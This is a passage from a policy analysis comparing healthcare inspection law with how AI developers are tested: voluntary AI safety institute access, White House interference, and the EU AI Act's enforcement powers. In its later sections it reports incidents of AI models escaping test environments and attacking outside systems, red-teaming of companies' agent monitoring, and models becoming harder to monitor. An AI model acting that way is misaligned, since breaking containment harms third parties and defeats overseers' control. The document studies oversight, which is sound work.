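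The CQC is also changing how it reaches its judgements, and has been piloting separate assessment frameworks for different kinds of care. CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation* explains that inspectors will stop making formal judgements on dozens of smaller points and will instead rate a service directly on each of the five main questions, using "structured professional judgement". This makes sense if the inspectors are experts, but it would be risky with generalists, who might be swayed by a confident chief executive.

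NHS Alliance's *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (2026), a survey published in November, found that trust leaders still encountered many of the problems from 2024, although some reported quicker and better reports. These leaders have their own reasons to complain, since the CQC inspects them. Still, two years of effort have only partly restored the regulator, even though its legal powers were never in question.

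### The four demands at a hospital

In a hospital version of the test case, managers might introduce a new model of infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. They put it on the wards over the objections of the nurses who tried it out, and the CQC hears about it.

Inspectors can arrive unannounced at any hour. The CQC arranges most visits in advance, normally with two weeks' notice according to Green and Jackson, but the Act does not require this. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but a hospital that refused them entry would seriously risk its registration and would have to explain the refusal to the press.

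Inspectors could interview the nurses in private. They could not compel a nurse who had resigned in protest to talk, because she would no longer be working at the premises and would not be an employee under regulation 10, but she could talk to them voluntarily. This is a serious gap, since people who lose an argument about safety are among the most likely to leave.

The Commission should be able to get the messages and trial records easily, either on the spot or through a written demand under section 64. The hospital could probably withhold its lawyers' letters, because although the four sections do not expressly exempt legal advice, English courts do not normally read general words as overriding legal privilege.

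The inspectors could look at the pump, photograph it and take it away. It is less clear whether they could run their own tests on it. They can require "facilities and assistance", but only to help them use their existing powers, and the Act does not list a power to test equipment. Britain has a separate regulator for medical devices, which would be better placed to dismantle the pump.

### The same sections at an AI developer

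Britain does not require AI developers to register, and its AI Security Institute tests their models only by agreement. If Parliament extended sections 62 to 65 to these companies, some phrases would need changing, but much of the wording could stay. Entry when "necessary or expedient", private interviews, and demands to anyone "accountable for" a record would all work reasonably well at an AI developer.

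| Wording in the 2008 Act | Difficulty at an AI developer | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| "regulated premises" | Staff work in several offices, at home and on rented servers | Cover any place where people train, test or run frontier models, but exempt private homes |
| "any person working at the premises" | The testers may work abroad or have resigned | Cover anyone who works, or has worked, on the model |
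| Checking a computer used "in connection with any documents or records" | This covers test logs but probably not new tests | Let inspectors test any saved version of a model, or order the developer to do so |
| "seize and remove" any item | A copy of the weights could leak | Keep weights on the developer's premises or in a secure facility |
| Records in a "legible" form | Nobody can read millions of model outputs one by one | Require searchable files, along with the scoring rules |
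| A fine of up to level 4 | £2,500 is trivial | Set the fine as a share of worldwide turnover |

Location is probably the hardest of these to fix. A British inspector cannot enter an office in San Francisco, whatever the statute provides. The duty to produce records kept elsewhere would help if somebody in the London office was accountable for them, but a developer could arrange for nobody there to be accountable. Registration would partly solve this, because Parliament could require any company offering a model in Britain to name a senior person in the country who must produce records from anywhere in the group.

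Parliament would also have to add provisions that the care legislation lacks, including a quick warrant procedure, a power to order developers to preserve messages and saved models, and protection for testers who could incriminate themselves or lose their jobs by answering. The fall in CQC inspections after 2019 strengthens the case for a fixed minimum number of visits, like the one American law once set for banks.

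## Voluntary access for AI safety institutes since 2023

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, mostly lack legal powers to demand access and see only what companies choose to show them. By contrast, the Care Quality Commission can demand a hospital's records without its consent. Even so, Britain's institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. Voluntary access depends on the goodwill of governments as well as developers. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

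### From Bletchley to the first agreements

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and set up its AI Safety Institute the same month. On the summit's second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, none of them Chinese, to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

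Governments and companies agreed to work together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. In a press release, the UK government (2023) described this as a move away from having only the companies judge these dangers. Governments also wanted to share their results with other countries "where relevant". The agreement was a political statement, not a contract, so a company that later withheld a model risked some embarrassment but no penalty.

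In 2024 the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's reliance on press reports points to another weakness of private, voluntary arrangements, which give Parliament no routine way to find out which developers have refused access.

The American agreements of August 2024 were more specific. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set the framework for the institute to receive major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would have access before and after a model's public release, and would work with the companies on research into measuring and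 reducing risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions without legally binding them, so neither company is likely to have faced a legal penalty for withholding a model.

The agreements allowed the institutes to publish some findings. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release, but called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

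In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A company can therefore keep its promise of access before release and still give testers too little time to find much.

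### New names, and the terms in late 2026

The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Neither change gave either institute the power to compel access. By October 2026 the American body had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

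Britain's AISI tests models before release if the developer agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Narayan (2026) said that it works closely with companies to assess their models' safeguards and suggests improvements. In July Narayan told Parliament that companies including Google DeepMind were already giving AISI recent models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They also note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

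The American terms are harder to describe because the government has kept some of them secret. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not disclose the text, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. The White House completed it weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. In September the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

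Hiding the terms of access is much harder to justify than hiding test questions, which may need to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass the tests. Outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept a commitment if they do not know what it promised.

On 29 September President Trump published a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies as a path towards self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Londono wrote for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers less regulation.

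The American testers have also moved closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A developer may be less willing to tell testers about a model's weaknesses if it thinks political staff will also hear about them.

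### Seventeen days without British access

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

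A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this was already policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if it leaked before anyone had fixed them. But Britain also has systems to protect, and AISI could do little to help while it waited for a model.

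Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. It announced that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI did not get these models for testing either, the second time in a month that this had happened with an Anthropic model.

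The practical effect probably differed between the models. Once a company releases a model to the public, AISI can query it like any customer, so it mainly loses the chance to find problems before release. If only selected American organisations may use a model, AISI cannot test it.

The White House dropped its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting, described this as a softer stance on international safety work, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. The interruption was short, but a frontier developer can launch several models in that time. It also came in a month when Anthropic's chief executive was publicly calling on governments to slow the pace of frontier AI, so a developer's support for regulation does not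 guarantee access.

A British law might not have prevented the episode. If Parliament had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, the company would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request, and it might well have sided with its home government. But the duty would have given it a reason to refuse the request or ask for an exception.

### What testers can learn at each depth of access

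The Bletchley statement and the American agreements, as the governments announced them, are mainly about access to models. How much testers learn depends on what they can do with a model and what else they can see.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. "Black-box" access means sending a model queries and reading its answers. "White-box" access lets testers see and work with the model's weights and internal activity. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model. The table builds on these categories.

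| Access | What testers can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Find harmful answers that any user could obtain | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter |
| Queries to a version with few safeguards | Measure more directly what the model is able to do | Abilities that further training would bring out |
| Weights and internal activity | Retrain the model, search systematically for weaknesses, study how it reaches an answer | What staff knew about a problem |
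| Company records and staff | Learn how the company tested the model and who objected | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

Querying a model is a better way to prove that it can do something than that it cannot. A tester who gets a model to write working instructions for an attack has shown that it can, but if the tester fails, the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

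White-box access reduces this uncertainty. For example, testers can retrain a copy of the model to stop it refusing requests, then see what it can do. Testers who can only query the model have to try to get past its refusals with prompts, which may not work. But nobody can yet determine everything a model can do by examining its weights, so a negative result is not conclusive even with white-box access.

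Casper and colleagues, much like Brundage and colleagues, propose limiting the risk of theft by having auditors work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection. Auditors would then depend on the developer's computers and staff.

Model access, however extensive, would not reveal that managers had overruled their own testers. An outsider who could only query the 2025 update to GPT-4o might have noticed that it flattered users, but would not have learned that some of OpenAI's testers already had doubts about it.

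### METR's invitations to OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the deepest voluntary access has gone to private organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* on 22 October 2026. OpenAI had let in one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had three weeks and deep access to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, as it stood on 21 July, and METR was able to publish critical findings.

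Anthropic had agreed to something similar earlier in the year, when David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of its internal monitoring and security (METR, 2026). The company gave Rein substantial access to relevant systems and information, and its employees answered questions and gave feedback throughout. This goes well beyond querying a model. It is also more than most inspection statutes would guarantee, because a power to interview employees does not ensure that they will be helpful.

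Both exercises had limits that the developers accepted or chose. They covered monitoring systems but not how managers decide to release a model. Three weeks is also a short time to understand a large company.

Another METR investigation at OpenAI, into the behaviour of the company's AI agents, shows how such terms can change. The original plan allowed METR's researchers two days on the premises. The data available to them turned out to be too limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run further experiments. The company deserves some credit for this, but METR needed an invitation for each return visit, whereas an inspector with legal powers could have insisted on staying.

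### The case for consent and the case against

Voluntary access can be arranged faster than legislation can be passed. Britain had an institute testing models within months of the Bletchley summit, while the legislation that ministers promised in 2024 has still not appeared. Voluntary agreements are also easy to change when a new kind of risk emerges, and they avoid the need to argue in court about whether model weights are an "article" or a "document".

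The argument from trust is more contested. Developers may tell a technical adviser about a weakness that they would hide from an official who could fine them, much as nuclear plant managers speak more freely to the industry's own reviewers than to regulators. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that AISI stay outside regulation because becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards on frontier models.

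Parliament could reconcile these positions by giving a separate regulator the power to demand access and letting it call on AISI's experts, roughly as British financial regulators use skilled persons. Developers would lose some trust in AISI, knowing that its experts might return with a legal order. But AISI could keep its ordinary work voluntary, and the regulator would need its powers only when cooperation failed.

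Another argument for voluntary access is that both sides have secrets to protect. A developer does not want its weights to leak, and a government testing whether a model could help build a weapon may use secret knowledge that it cannot share with the developer. Close cooperation makes both problems easier to handle. However, bank and nuclear inspectors also handle secrets, and they have compulsory powers, so this is mostly an argument for good security.

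The main objection to relying on consent is that access is least dependable when testing matters most. A developer that is proud of its model has little to lose from an outside test, but one that has just overruled its own staff has good reason to offer a later date, a different version or fewer weeks. An institute may also soften its criticism of one test because it needs to be invited to the next. There is little public evidence that AISI has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

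The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI could therefore find a serious danger in testing and advise the developer, and the developer could ignore the advice.

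Because AISI's position is weak, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it rely less on early access and instead help build up the British AI testing industry and do research on subjects such as verification. This work would be useful to a future inspectorate, but it would give the government little information about an unreleased model in San Francisco.

### British plans for legal powers

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also spoke of making the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI.

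In its response to the Commons science committee, the UK government agreed that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult on it "shortly". It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, this was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. A statute can make an institute permanent and independent without giving it any right of access to models.

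By the summer of 2026 ministers sounded less committed. Narayan wrote in April that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and told Parliament in July only that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Britain had not announced mandatory testing before release when eWeek reported on the subject in August.

Pressure from Parliament grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the current law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee focused mainly on harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners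 and unfair discipline at work. A bill written for those problems might give a regulator strong powers over employers and police forces that use AI, but little power to inspect frontier developers.

The business committee's report of 18 November identifies ten gaps in British law, several of which concern things an inspector of an AI developer would need. These gaps include the lack of statutory powers for model access, the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, insufficient controls on models that companies use internally, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee also recognises that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

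The prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers to start by working with other countries. At the United Nations in September, he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, with Britain as an honest broker. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, President Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for humans to keep control of AI and for mandatory measures before release. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

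Burnham returned to the subject before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows Burnham quoting a letter, sent the day before, in which AISI warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, had asked about this risk. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation.

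There is a reasonable case for this order. The events of September suggest that American cooperation matters more than the wording of a British statute, and a developer might delay launching in Britain if only Britain demanded access. But international agreement on inspection tends to be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about six years to approve the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq. A principle that humans should control AI also does not give officials the right to read a test log. Parliament could pass a short law on model access and company records while the talks continue, and drop or change it if they succeed.

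### The four demands without legal powers

The test case applies here unchanged, because it concerns an AI developer that has released a model over its testers' objections. AISI hears about the dispute and asks the company for access. CAISI would be in much the same position under the voluntary American arrangements.

AISI could not enter the office unannounced. It could ask for a visit, and the company could agree, suggest next month or decline.

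AISI could interview the testers in private if both they and the company agreed. Anthropic made staff available to METR, so such an agreement is plausible for a technical exercise. A company would be much warier of interviews about its decision to overrule the testers. The testers could still approach AISI without the company's consent, but they might breach a confidentiality agreement, and the business committee considers British protection for whistleblowers insufficient.

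The messages and test records would be just as hard to get. A developer might readily share its test scores, since it would probably publish some of them anyway, but it would have little reason to hand over an email in which a manager dismissed a warning. If it sent only some of this material, AISI could not order it to produce or preserve the rest.

An institute has a better chance of examining the model than of meeting the other demands. AISI may have tested a version before release, so it could compare its own results with the company's account. It might even have raised the same objection as the company's testers. But if the developer changed the model afterwards, or never shared it, AISI would need permission to test the disputed version, and the company could offer the public version instead.

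## EU powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union can compel AI developers to give the kind of access that British and American testers must request. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act of 2024 has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe, test those models, and fine companies that refuse. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this work. By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly confirmed only written requests, so nobody yet knows how well the stronger powers work.

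### Which companies and models the powers cover

The Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, even if they have no office in Europe. A frontier developer in San Francisco could avoid most of the rules by not offering its models in the EU.

Every provider has to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk", and Article 55 gives their providers extra duties. The law firm WSGR lists these as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4o, which flattered users after an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

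Article 88 makes the Commission, not national regulators, responsible for enforcing these duties. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) sees this as an advantage over EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce slowly and inconsistently.

### From conversation to fine

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss a provider's practices informally | At any time |
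| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
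| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a financial penalty | After the provider has responded to preliminary findings |

The Commission can skip the earlier steps and begin with an evaluation if it is investigating the systemic risk of a very capable model, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

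The European Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues began in the year before August 2026, when companies already had duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should learn about such a model before its launch.

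Articles 91 and 92 set no deadline for the AI Office to escalate, so a preference for dialogue could lead to delays like those before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

Article 93 also allows settlements. If a provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, as Christoph explains. A settlement could fix a dangerous practice without years of litigation, but it could also end an inquiry before anyone had established, for example, why managers overruled their testers. Christoph also warns that providers will notice if the first settlements contain only vague assurances.

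### The cost of refusing

*Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider broke the Act's main rules, ignored a request for information, gave a misleading answer, withheld access to a model or failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

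Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request for information or deny access to a model. The official text, as it stood on 27 July 2026, has no lower maximum for these cases. The figures match those in Article 99 for giving false information to national authorities, so Christoph may have confused the two provisions.

Setting the same maximum fine for refusing access as for breaking the rules is sensible. If the fine for refusing were much lower, a company with a serious breach to hide could save money by refusing. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The fine would be a weaker deterrent for a young developer whose turnover last year was small compared with the money it has raised since.

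Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it lists only fines among the Commission's powers. Although the Commission can consider how long a refusal lasts when it sets a fine, a penalty that grew daily would put more pressure on a company to hand over its records while they were still useful.

### Whether a provider must answer a "simple request"

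Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information". A company may decline a simple request under Article 75a, which mainly concerns AI systems such as chatbots, so a provider could conclude from the title that answering was optional.

A provider of general-purpose AI models probably has to answer a request for information even if the letter has "simple" in its title. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the article has no separate category of voluntary requests. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. However, the letter must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information but need not warn of a fine for failing to reply, so a company that ignored a "simple" request might argue that it had not been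 negligent.

The Commission does not seem to plan to fine companies for ignoring a first request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, reports that companies have a legal duty to answer. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. A developer could therefore probably gain some time by not answering a simple request, despite its duty to do so.

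A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for errors. If the courts extend the *Orkem* rule from competition law, the provider will not have to admit a breach.

### How far evaluators can see into a model

*Article 92* lets the Commission ask for access to a model through APIs, which let other programs send it queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

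Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the means to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators are using it. The access may include everything the provider's own employees have. This is at least as much as the "white-box" access that Casper and colleagues recommend, and considerably more than an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can count on.

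The regulation also rules out some ways a provider could formally comply while making the test useless. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially hinder an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how many queries it must handle, which matters because a thorough test may need many thousands of answers.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would track what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests secret. But companies also use these logs to detect theft. Without them, the provider might not notice if someone took over an evaluator's account while it had access to the weights. The regulation allows the order only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, so the Commission may have to find a compromise, such as letting a third party hold the logs.

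The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover weights, which evaluators need for some important tests. A developer might make the weaker argument that the Act mentions source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation can only fill in details.

### "Internal access" and the developer's offices

The regulation lists "internal access" among the kinds of access the Commission can request. The phrase comes between APIs and source code in an article about access to models, so it most naturally refers to the tools that a company's own staff use to run a model. It almost certainly does not allow officials to enter a developer's offices. Article 92 does not mention premises. EU legislators included an entry power, with judicial authorisation, in Article 75a, and European courts would be reluctant to infer a second one from two words in a technical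 regulation.

Evaluators could still gain entry to a developer's premises. A developer may let its staff use the most sensitive models only from a secure room, or keep the weights on machines with no outside connection. If the Commission asked for the same access as those employees, the developer might have to let evaluators in, though it could refuse and risk a fine. Once inside, the evaluators would have the right to examine only the model, so they could not search offices or question employees.

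### Outside experts and confidential papers

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them from a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire them through a public tender.

The experts' independence is a concern, as it is with Britain's skilled persons. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably realistic given the small number of candidates. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the provider has proved "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Objections should therefore not delay many evaluations.

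Experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols throughout their appointment. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it may not disclose business secrets except under the Act or the regulation's rules on access to the file. It can make companies justify secrecy claims document by document, which should discourage them from marking everything confidential.

A provider facing a fine has a right to see the Commission's evidence, which can include documents from whistleblowers. A few of the provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, although they may not pass the contents on to the company. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for the proceedings accepts that they may be disclosed in this way. A tester who sends in emails about an overruled objection should therefore assume that the company's outside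 lawyers could read them. The Commission can withhold a document if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the company's need for it in its defence, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Commission generally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times.

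### Stopping a release in an emergency

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures under the regulation even before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the rules by the provider.

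This power would be most useful if a tester contacted the AI Office shortly before a release. A tester's objection does not by itself show a breach, but the Commission might reach a *prima facie* finding if it learned that managers had skipped a risk assessment or reported a test that nobody had run.

The legal basis for interim orders is less secure than for model access. The regulation relies on Articles 92 and 101, which let the Commission set the arrangements for evaluations and fines but do not mention interim orders. A developer that lost an important launch to such an order would have a strong incentive to argue in court that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an interim order only imposes the restriction earlier.

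### The first requests, from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from some developers of the most advanced models:

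- how they protect models and buildings, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had not published the required form on their training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen would not name any recipients, and said some providers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients, but notes that the Commission had not published a full list.

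The security questions followed disclosures by two AI companies. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that day that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other topics, whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen also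 said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

Five days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen said that companies had received requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The topics are so similar to those of August that it is unclear whether these were new letters. Either way, the AI Office used a formal request after voluntary disclosure had fallen short, which is how the Commission had said it would use its powers.

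In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises an article by Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

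The AI Office had to ask companies how many incidents had occurred, which suggests it has no reliable count of its own. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' reporting that members of the Scientific Panel had already warned that many incidents might go unreported. If the AI Office relies on companies' own counts, it also relies on their judgment of what qualifies as an incident.

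None of the topics the Commission has made public concerns disagreements among a company's staff, which may be an oversight. Huxiu reports that, according to safety experts, OpenAI's team had observed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. An inspector would want to know who noticed them, whether anyone asked for the training to stop, and who decided to continue. A general question about changes in safety practice might not reveal these details.

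Bloomberg reported that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The breaches had become public about five months earlier.

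### The dispute over models under test

Both companies' models broke into outside systems during testing, and the Act was written mainly for models on the market. The companies could rely on three provisions:

- The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces this wording.
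- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses only for scientific research and development.

Huxiu concludes that the Act's definitions together leave a gap for unreleased models, however dangerous. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

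An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why regulators should care about an escape, but it is hard to find a basis for the official's view in the Act's text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for others to distribute or use, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

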